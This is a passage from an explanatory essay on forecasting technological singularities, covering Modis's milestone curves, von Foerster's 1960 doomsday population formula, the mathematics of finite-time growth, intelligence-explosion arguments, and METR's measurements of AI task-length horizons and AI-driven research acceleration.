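Modis's most ambitious S-curve covers the whole history of the universe. He collected 302 events from fifteen lists and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. Kurzweil's charts of major events use the same data, which Modis had published in two articles.

To turn dates into a measure of change, he defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all 28 were equally important. If I is their common importance and ΔT the gap before the next milestone, the change is

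ΔC = I / ΔT

A milestone followed by a short gap therefore counts as a large change. Modis plotted the change against milestone number rather than year, and fitted both an exponential curve and the bell-shaped curve of a logistic's growth rate. The two fitted about equally well except at the last point, where the bell-shaped curve fitted better. He called this weak evidence and relied more on the forecasts.

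| Milestone | Date from the bell-shaped curve | Date from the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

In the exponential column, each gap is about 47 percent as long as the one before. The first gap is almost 14 years, and all the gaps add up to only 26 years, even if there are infinitely many. By Modis's calculation, a milestone would arrive every six days in 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later.

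This growth is therefore hyperbolic in calendar years, and exponential only when the horizontal axis counts milestones. The absence of the predicted milestones refuted a hyperbolic forecast, but not Kurzweil's forecast for computing, which never becomes infinite.

The bell-shaped curve is symmetrical, so its forecast gaps of 38, 45, 68 and 124 years roughly repeat the past gaps in reverse order. Modis concludes from the same symmetry that the universe will last about another 15 billion years.

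In September 2021 Modis was asked for an update at a symposium in Prague. He published it the next year and later posted it online as *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). Under the exponential trend, five new milestones should have occurred by then, but he had seen none. He kept his dates of 2033 and 2078, and suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and other fields, and the 2078 milestone might be teleportation or the creation of life. The biochemist Paul Boyer, a Nobel laureate who supplied one of the original lists of milestones, had proposed gloomier ones, in which humans first devastate the environment and then disappear.

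In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a new milestone comparable to the internet. It came ten years earlier than his bell-shaped curve had predicted and fourteen years later than the first date the exponential had given. His curve predicted the number of milestones much better than the exponential did. He has since fitted a new curve to 14 milestones of human history, beginning with the control of fire, and expects the next around 2050. In 2012 he had placed the peak of change in the mid-1990s, but *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) puts AI at the top of the curve, so the peak is now later.

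Modis chose many of the milestones himself. One of the original lists was a biology professor's assignment for a class, another consisted of Modis's own guesses, and Boyer's had no dates, so Modis added them. For the new set, he wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates. Two laureates and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions to a list he had already drawn up. ChatGPT supplied another 25 milestones, which Modis checked and edited.

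The choice of a single milestone can reverse the result. An acquaintance told Modis that he should have included Facebook, which was "just as important as the Internet". Modis doubted that Thomas Edison would have agreed. But if Modis had counted smartphones and social media as a milestone dated 2008, the gap after the internet would have been 13 years, almost exactly what the exponential predicted. His latest list includes social media, but as part of the AI milestone, dated 2023.

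Modis himself raises the possibility that milestones seem to crowd together near the present only because people remember recent events better than distant ones. If so, the data support neither his bell-shaped curve nor Kurzweil's acceleration.

### The replies by Vinge and Kurzweil

The 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses* printed two replies with Modis's chapter. Kurzweil wrote a long, annoyed reply complaining that Modis attacks a straw man, since *The Singularity Is Near* makes the same point about S-curves. He says his law concerns the price-performance and capacity of information technology, so car accidents, AIDS and economic output are irrelevant. He argues that even internet use should be measured in bits, or bits per dollar, rather than users, because "the number of people doing anything is going to saturate".

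Kurzweil is right that car accidents and AIDS are irrelevant, and Modis admitted in 2006 that he gave up reading Kurzweil's book steadily at around page 150. But Modis points out that the book's own exponential charts include economic output and the spread of the internet, so Kurzweil can hardly call those irrelevant once someone finds S-curves in them. Kurzweil also wrote that the price-performance of computing was improving faster and faster, using a chart that ended in 2008. Later data show that the improvement had already begun to slow.

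In a short, friendly reply, Vinge admires the scale of the analysis but thinks the question is how much computation and software superhuman intelligence requires, and whether progress will get that far. Modis's computing figures don't help Modis's case on this question, because the ceiling he proposed in 2006, 10²⁵ operations per second, is a billion times Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain.

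## The 1960 forecast for 13 November 2026

An exponential curve never reaches infinity. A singularity in the literal sense, a date on which some quantity becomes infinite, requires a curve that grows faster than an exponential. The most famous attempt to find one in real data was about human population rather than computers. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that world population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

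### A growth rate that rises with numbers

The article starts from the usual equation for a population with unlimited food and no enemies:

dN/dt = a · N

Here N is the number of individuals and a is the birth rate minus the death rate. If a stays constant, growth is exponential. If a falls as N rises, as it does among animals competing for food, growth is logistic. Von Foerster and his colleagues thought humans were different because they communicate. People form coalitions, and in the end the whole species can act like a single player in a game against nature. A bigger coalition should be more inventive and better at keeping its members alive, so a should rise with N. They therefore tried

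a = a₀ · N^(1/k)

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and got

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Because k was 0.99, the growth rate was almost proportional to the number of people, which makes the curve nearly hyperbolic. Each doubling takes about half of the time left before 2026.87. A doubling that starts in 1960 takes 34 years, and one that starts in 2016 takes five and a half.

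The estimates typically differed from the curve by only 7 percent, though the oldest were little better than guesses. The formula gives 95 million people for the year 1, while most modern estimates range from about 170 to 300 million. In News.at's *Weltuntergang am 13.11.2026* (2026), the demographer Dalkhat Ediev calls the fit exceptional only from 1600 to the mid-twentieth century. Von Foerster and his colleagues pointed out, for fun, that the formula puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

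They also argued that the forecast was safe. They wrote that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and that by 1960 they had to extend the data by only 4 percent. But the 4 percent is a share of the years, and in those years the formula climbs from 3 billion people to infinity. That takes infinitely many doublings, compared with about five in the two thousand years before.

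### How seriously they meant the date

The fit put doomsday at 2026.87, plus or minus five and a half years. Von Foerster looked for a suitable day near the middle of that range and found a Friday the 13th, according to a *Science* news report reprinted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). 13 November was also his birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says "It was a joke" in Gibbs's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (2026).

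The tone of the rest is harder to judge. In *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, the historian MacEachern (2026) went through von Foerster's papers and found that the authors had first planned to have humanity "choke" to death, then changed this to the funnier "squeezed to death". Von Foerster had trained as a magician, and he defended the article in print without ever breaking character. The papers also show that he fell for the same kind of deadpan humor himself when he wrote a withering reply to a letter that *Science* was about to publish. He learned at the last minute that the letter was a joke and had to revise his reply in a hurry.

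Rocha had discussed the 1960 article with von Foerster. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), he writes that von Foerster wanted to show how hopeless it is to apply a fixed model to people, who adapt, and to persuade them to limit their numbers before shortages did. The 1960 article does end by proposing a "peoplo-stat" that would hold population steady as a thermostat holds temperature. It would have to cut the birth rate by about half, to a little over two children per family. Von Foerster and his co-authors probably meant the warning seriously and the date as a joke.

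### Where population left the curve

| Year | Formula (billions) | World population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.8 |
| Late 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 |

In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn predicted that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". But it was fairly accurate for more than thirty years, and at first it was too low. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the actual population was still above the formula's figure in 1994, halfway to the forecast date. The difference was tiny by then, and soon afterwards the formula overtook the actual population and the gap grew.

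World population growth fell below the rate the formula required around 1975, about twenty years before the population itself fell below the forecast. In the late 1960s the population was growing by about 2 percent a year, faster than the 1.7 percent the formula required. The required rate kept rising while the actual rate fell, and by 2000 the formula required 3.7 percent while the actual rate was below 1.4. The population took longer to fall below the forecast because the rapid growth of the 1960s had put it ahead.

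According to Ediev, population growth had accelerated mainly because fewer children died, and once child mortality was low, it had little further to fall. After that, only more births could have kept the acceleration going, and there is a biological limit to how many children women can have. The formula required growth of 4 percent a year by 2002, about the rate at which Kenya grew at its peak around 1980, and 14 percent by 2020. Instead, fertility fell from five children per woman in 1960 to 2.2 now, according to the mathematician Hart (2026) in *News just in*, while births per thousand people fell from 32 to 16.

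That is the halving the article had called for, and it happened mostly without the heavy taxes on large families that the article mentioned. Population still grows because death rates also fell and many countries have young populations. Ediev says people evidently had the "peoplo-stat" built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children.

People continued to cooperate as von Foerster had described, inventing things and feeding a much larger population. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer described a feedback loop in which more people produce more ideas, and the resulting technology feeds more people. The link from better technology to more people broke because richer families chose to have fewer children. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, argues that this prevented a singularity, and that AI could restart the loop by allowing money to add researchers without population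 growth.

When the date came, the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna held a two-day "Doomsday Conference" about failed forecasts, according to Life.ru's *В Вене собрались учёные обсуждать «несостоявшийся конец света»* (2026). According to LiFO's *Παρασκευή και 13 Νοεμβρίου 2026* (2026), some of the scientists there joked that they had already phoned their partners to say goodbye. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This is true of the formula but a little unfair to the article, which urged people to do so. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, observed that dozens of countries now worry about too few births.

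The economist Javier Birchenall made the criticism closest to Hofstadter's. In a *Science* essay quoted by News.at, he accepted that the mathematics was valid but said the mistake was treating temporary demographic changes as timeless universal laws. He warned against extrapolating today's falling birth rates in the same way. Rocha complains that Birchenall missed the joke, but they agree that extrapolation is dangerous.

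### Which growth laws have a date of infinity

The population formula is one case of a general law in which the growth of a quantity N depends on a power of N:

dN/dt = c · N^(1+e)

(The exponent e is just a number here, not the base of natural logarithms.) The percentage growth rate is c · N^e, so e measures the strength of the feedback, that is, how much faster N grows because it is already large. Dividing both sides by N^(1+e) and integrating from a starting value N₀ gives, for any e other than zero,

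N₀^(−e) − N^(−e) = e · c · t

If e is above zero, N^(−e) shrinks towards nothing as N grows, so N becomes infinite when the right side equals N₀^(−e). Writing g₀ for the growth rate at the start, this happens after the time

t = 1 / (e · g₀)

For population in 1960, e was 1/0.99, or 1.01, and the formula's growth rate was 1.48 percent a year, which gives 67 years.

If e is zero, the growth rate stays constant, so the curve is exponential and there is no such date. If e is negative, growth is slower than exponential. The table shows a quantity that starts out growing by 10 percent a year, compounded continuously.

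| e | Infinite after | Growth factor after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | – |
| 0.5 | 20 years | – |
| 0.1 | 100 years | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 years | 169 |
| 0 | Never | 148 |
| −0.5 | Never | 12 |
| −1 | Never | 6 |

Any positive e is enough for the quantity to reach infinity in a finite time, because each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time of the one before, and those times add up to a finite total. Kurzweil's double exponential accelerates but never reaches infinity, because its growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the quantity. Its successive doublings take roughly T, T/2, T/3, T/4 and so on, which add up without limit.

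Unlike a knee, the date on which a curve becomes infinite does not depend on the units. Counting people in pairs changes c but not e or the growth rate. Even the logarithm of the population would become infinite on the same day.

### The argument from feedback

Some advocates of a singularity answer Hofstadter by giving up extrapolation. They claim that machines able to improve themselves would set off a feedback loop, whatever the earlier trend in computing. The classic statement is I. J. Good's from 1965, which the computer scientist Ed Felten quotes in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post for CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can,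 and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His argument doesn't depend on Moore's law and gives no date.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, separated these ideas into three schools in his 2007 essay "Three Major Singularity Schools". Kurzweil's "accelerating change" school forecasts by extending curves. The "event horizon" school, which Yudkowsky traces to Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what minds smarter than human ones will do. The "intelligence explosion" school is Good's. Yudkowsky pointed out that the three claims are logically distinct and conflict in their strong forms, since a future that nobody can foresee is hard to reconcile with a timetable. Hofstadter's objection to trends therefore applies to the first school but not to the third.

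Yudkowsky compared an intelligence explosion to a nuclear chain reaction. In his comparison, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average were only half an improvement, the first would lead to one more in total and the process would die out. The comparison explains the threshold well, but a chain reaction grows exponentially until it runs out of fuel or blows itself apart, so even a runaway process of this kind has no date at which it becomes infinite.

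The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into premises in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010):

1. There will be human-level AI before long, by which he meant within centuries.
2. If there is human-level AI, AI above the human level will follow soon after, within decades.
3. If there is AI above the human level, superintelligence will follow soon after. It would be as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

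Each premise has the qualification "absent defeaters", such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. To support the third premise, which contains the feedback, Chalmers also assumed that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10 percent better than its designers, the fiftieth is 117 times as good as the starting point. If the gain halves each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, no generation is more than about 21 percent better than the starting point. Chalmers listed such diminishing returns among the obstacles that could stop the series.

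Even without diminishing returns, the premises do not determine the shape of the curve. If every generation takes a year to design, growth is exponential. If better machines also work faster, so that each generation takes a tenth less calendar time than the last, infinitely many generations fit into ten years. Chalmers discusses a version of this called the "speed explosion", which Yudkowsky described in 1996. Machines that double their own speed every two years of their working time would need two calendar years for the first doubling, one year for the second and six months for the third, and would reach infinite speed after four years. This is the case where e equals 1 in the formula above. It assumes that nothing has to wait for a factory or a slow experiment.

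### Felten's objection

Felten knew of no theoretical basis for a literal singularity in machine intelligence, which would require the doubling time to shrink to zero. He was right that even ordinary superexponential growth, such as a double exponential, does not reach infinity. He also wrote that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially, but human population is a large exception.

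The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this objection in a comment under the post. He wrote that population once grew by 0.001 percent a year, then by 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent. He agreed that growth rates cannot rise forever, but asked whether technology allows growth of 10 or 100 percent a year, which most people would count as a singularity.

Felten's next post makes a better argument, based on chess. Boing Boing's *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018) quotes his example, in which the best programs' ratings rose almost linearly for more than thirty years while computing power and algorithm quality both grew exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, added intelligence brings diminishing returns. Felten calculated for Princeton CITP that if intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows like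 T · log(T), "barely more than linear", which is close to e = −1 in the general law. He concluded that Good was not justified in writing "unquestionably", and that believers in an intelligence explosion have to show why machine design would differ from chess.

However, the chess example depends on the choice of scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so an extra 100 points always multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about 1.8. The straight line in ratings is therefore an exponential in odds. Felten calls the rating the natural measure of skill, but a defender of Good could use the odds instead and get constant percentage growth. Intelligence has no unit comparable to a head count, so e is much harder to measure for machines than it was for population.

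### What it takes to know e

The research on chips by Bloom and colleagues shows how much depends on the missing number. If growth is proportional to research effort, their figures imply that each 1 percent rise in the transistor count made further percentage gains about 0.19 percent harder (6.8 percent yearly growth in effort divided by 35 percent in transistors). If chips did the research themselves, and effort rose in proportion to the number of transistors, e would be 1 − 0.19, or 0.81, and growth starting at 35 percent a year would reach infinity in three and a half years. If effort rose only with the tenth root of the transistor count, because factories and experiments slowed the research, e would be 0.10 − 0.19, or −0.09, and growth would not reach infinity on any date.

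Bloom's data cannot show which of the two cases holds, because people did the research in that period. The figure of 0.19 is also probably too low, because it leaves out the help researchers had from computers. Researchers have only recently begun to measure how much AI speeds up AI research.

In *Fund UberTool?*, the economist Robin Hanson imagines a company whose tools improve one another in secret until it can outdo the rest of the economy. By his count, at most three such episodes of mutual improvement in history have noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy. Useful feedback of this kind is common, then, but it is rarely strong enough to transform the world. A machine that replaces the researchers would be an unusual tool, however, so the historical record may not apply to it.

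Good and Chalmers escape Hofstadter's criticism in its original form, because they argue from a condition to a consequence rather than extending a line on a chart. But anyone who wants a speed or a date from the argument needs a value for e and must assume that it stays constant. Von Foerster had a mechanism, two thousand years of data and an exponent with a stated error of about 1 percent, yet within about fifteen years the exponent had changed sign. Between 1970 and 2026 population rose from 3.7 to 8.3 billion while its growth rate fell by more than half, which corresponds to an e of about −1. Growth has been roughly linear throughout, at some 70 to 90 million people a year.

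Philosophers still disagree about how much the argument proves. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that it rests on insufficiently supported growth assumptions, and names Chalmers among the defenders who fail to support them. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* accepts that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but argues that self-improvement could plausibly change what AI systems can do quickly enough to matter for safety.

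The second position is easier to defend because it doesn't require growth to become infinite. The chip example gave a discouraging exponent of −0.09. With that exponent, if automated research initially improved some measure of AI by 100 percent a year, compounded continuously, the growth rate would fall every year. The measure would still rise more than a thousandfold in ten years, unless it reached a limit first.

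## The length of tasks that AI systems can do

Many current forecasts of advanced AI extrapolate the length of tasks that AI systems can do, a newer exponential trend than the price of computing. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures this length for software tasks. In March 2025 it reported that the length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the *New York Times* has compared METR's chart to Moore's law. The chart avoids one weakness of Kurzweil's forecast because METR tests what the software can do, whereas Kurzweil had to argue that cheap hardware would lead to intelligent software.

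### How METR measures a time horizon

An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long human experts take. METR now uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from looking up a fact to doing jobs that would take a person more than a day. Each comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

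METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and times them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person took one hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29 percent of the tasks, too few people succeeded or the times were unusable, so METR relies on an expert's estimate.

Each AI model then gets the same instructions and some software tools, and tries every task six times. METR fits a curve that gives the model's chance of success, p, on a task of length t:

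ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

A more capable model has a higher α, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At 50 percent success the left side is zero, so the time horizon is

t₅₀ = 2^(α/β)

METR estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours 17 minutes, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take 25 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.56, so doubling the length of a task cuts GPT-5's odds of success by 43 percent. On the same curve, GPT-5 has about a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person eight hours.

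Finally, METR plots each model's horizon against its release date on a logarithmic scale. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, point out that METR doesn't use the release dates to fit the curves, so the method doesn't force the points onto a straight line.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time people need for the tasks, which AI agents usually finish several times faster. A model's chance of success varies among two-hour tasks rather than being even on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so its two-hour tasks are closer to what a new employee could do in two hours than to what an experienced one could.

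### Seven months, then four, then three

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) announced the seven-month doubling time and reported that the time people need for a task strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) replaced some tasks and increased the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, 2026 tasks | Growth per year, 2026 tasks |
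|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

(The figure of 196 days in the third column still uses the original tasks for the oldest models, which METR could not test again.)

Part of the acceleration in the table comes from the choice of tasks, not from better models. When METR changed the tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The new tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by a fifth. METR thinks they differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

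METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. It also warned that measuring these capabilities is becoming more difficult. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR had added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train models heavily on coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder for a computer to check whether a model has chosen a good research question.

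### Several curves through the same points

METR itself interprets the trend as a steady exponential. For models released up to March 2025, it found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve.

Others see a faster exponential that began around 2024. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The faster pace would be temporary if it came from companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. This training started from a very small share of their computing, and once it takes a large share, it can grow only as fast as the total.

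"AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025, treats the trend as superexponential, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. If each takes, say, 10 percent less time, the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date, as population did in von Foerster's formula.

The growth could also follow an S-curve, but METR does not fit one because it has seen no slowdown and small changes in the early data would give very different ceilings. The same problem made Modis's ceilings unreliable. Because the growth rate has risen, the formula for estimating a ceiling from slowing growth gives no finite answer here. Any particular ceiling can still be checked against later models. In mid-January 2026 the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours, so anyone who thought growth was past its midpoint had to expect a ceiling of less than about ten hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about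 twelve hours the next month.

The table extends each reading from that twelve-hour point. The superexponential starts with a doubling time of 120 days, and each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. The S-curve starts with the doubling time since 2023 and has an arbitrary ceiling of 100 hours.

| Reading | End of 2026 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential, 196 days | 38 hours | 140 hours |
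| Exponential since 2023, 131 days | 68 hours | 470 hours |
| Exponential since 2024, 89 days | 156 hours | 2,700 hours |
| Superexponential | 99 hours | 3,500 hours (infinite in May 2029) |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 100 hours | 44 hours | 84 hours |

At the end of 2026, the S-curve is within 15 percent of the steady exponential, and the superexponential is between the two faster exponentials. METR says its January 2026 tasks give unreliable results above 16 hours, so that test cannot tell any of the curves apart by then. Nguyen and Fithian cite a February 2026 post by Jonas Moss, who says in its title that METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories.

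### How dated forecasts have done

On 14 January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 60 percent chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. The historical trend gave a little under 20 hours, and she raised that figure to account for the recent acceleration. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours.

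Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, half her median forecast, though the 95 percent range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. She changed her mind anyway because ten months of progress remained. The model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in METR's tests at least once. Even the slowest curve in the table above rises from 12 hours to 38 by the end of the year, near the top of her original range.

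| Forecast | Prediction | Later figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's seven-month trend, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 hours by February 2026 | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | Too low |
| Greenblatt's fast scenario for 2025 | 8 hours by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too high |
| "AI 2027", at 80% success | 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About 1 hour in February 2026 | Too high |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | 12 hours by February | Probably too low |

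Greenblatt had found the arguments for such fast progress reasonably compelling, but had not predicted eight hours outright. A commenter read the "AI 2027" figure off the scenario's superexponential line, in a discussion of GPT-5 under tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025). Another commenter noted that scores on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, were also behind the scenario's forecast, at 75 percent instead of 85.

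The steady exponential underestimated growth, and the best-known superexponential overestimated it. Extrapolating the faster pace seen since 2024 would have been more accurate than either, but in early 2025 there was only about a year of data to support it.

### What the hours measure

The human timings for the longest tasks are weak, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. If METR's timings were off by as much as individual people's times differ, all the time horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting failed human attempts would raise them by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every task takes twice as long as METR estimates, all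 the points on a logarithmic chart move up by the same distance and the slope stays the same.

If METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short compared with those for the easy ones, which could change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem, which is that equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty. They replaced log₂ t in METR's curve with a flexible function, f, that can rise at a different rate in each range of task lengths:

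ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

The fitted function is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 2-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. This version predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's did, especially for models of the GPT-4 era.

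Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results to compare them with METR's horizons, the two series were almost identical (R² = 0.996). METR's trend line therefore seems to track ability well, even where its values in minutes are misleading. Horizons grow exponentially because ability grows steadily and a task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nobody knows whether that relationship holds for tasks longer than about 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly with task length beyond that point, horizons could increase sharply without any unusual gain in ability, and if it rises steeply, they could stall while models keep improving.

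Cotra suspects something like a flat stretch. Several people can't usefully split the work of debugging one failing test, but a team can and usually does split a month-long project. If AI agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks and divide larger projects among themselves, they might be able to handle projects of any length, which would make their time horizon infinite even though their ability was still limited. She doubts this would fully work, since splitting a six-month project cleanly might itself be a two-month task.

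The limited length of the tasks also widens the error ranges. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent, and when a model solves most of the longest tasks, that crossing lies near or beyond the end of the data. For Claude Opus 4.5, the top of the 95 percent range was 4.4 times the estimate on the original tasks and 2.3 times after METR added longer ones. For Opus 4.6, it rose to 5.5 times. METR added its warning about readings above 16 hours in May 2026, on the day it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Nguyen and Fithian describe that model's result as the chart's last point.

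The time a task takes people is a weaker predictor of AI success outside the kinds of task METR uses. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of operating ordinary computer programs, 76 percent of the tasks that take people over two hours were hard for AI agents, but so were 44 percent of those that take under half an hour. Agents often struggle to see and click the right things on a screen, however short the task is. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats the resulting time horizons as summaries of one benchmark rather than fixed properties of a model. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, presents the doubling trend "as measured and reported, not as a law".

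### Real work at OpenAI and Google

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. According to Naam, the horizon that METR's trend implies for the same models at 80 percent success is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in the original "AI 2027" scenario are 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

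Naam also estimates that the best models of September 2026 would have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent success on METR's tasks. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so those internal horizons would be about 12 and 9 minutes.

METR could accept most of this. It says its tasks are cleaner than real work, AI agents do worse on messy tasks, and it expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Someone who knows a project well also finishes a job faster than METR's contractors would, which shortens the recorded horizon. A constant gap would only delay the trend. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or less than two years at the pace METR has measured since 2023.

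But Naam says the gap is growing. Between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than METR's trend or "AI 2027" would suggest. This is the more damaging part of his case because it concerns the rate of growth, though four months at one company is very little data.

Naam lists three objections from readers. The first is that he estimated METR horizons for the newest models from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, instead of using measured horizons. The second is that this conversion may be poor, especially above 16 hours. The third is that Anthropic, which has published less of this data, may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam blames Anthropic for the missing figures, but without them his comparison omits the company that matters most to the latest forecasts.

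The third objection is that some of the tasks people give AI at work may be impossible. Suppose 15 percent of requests are impossible, whatever their length. To succeed 80 percent of the time overall, a model must then succeed on 94 percent of the rest. On GPT-5's curve, the 80 percent horizon is 5.5 times as long as the 94 percent horizon. Impossible requests could therefore explain a good part of a 33-fold gap, but they could explain a slower rise only if their share was increasing.

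### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The feedback argument for an intelligence explosion depends on AI making AI progress faster. The most important evidence for this so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff. According to the summary by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, METR concluded that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

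Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. The remaining evidence is mainly a chart of Anthropic's own version of the ECI, called AECI, which includes models the company has not released.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power. If algorithms normally provide half of it and computing power does not speed up, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If they provide two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour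 and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, so improving algorithms two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

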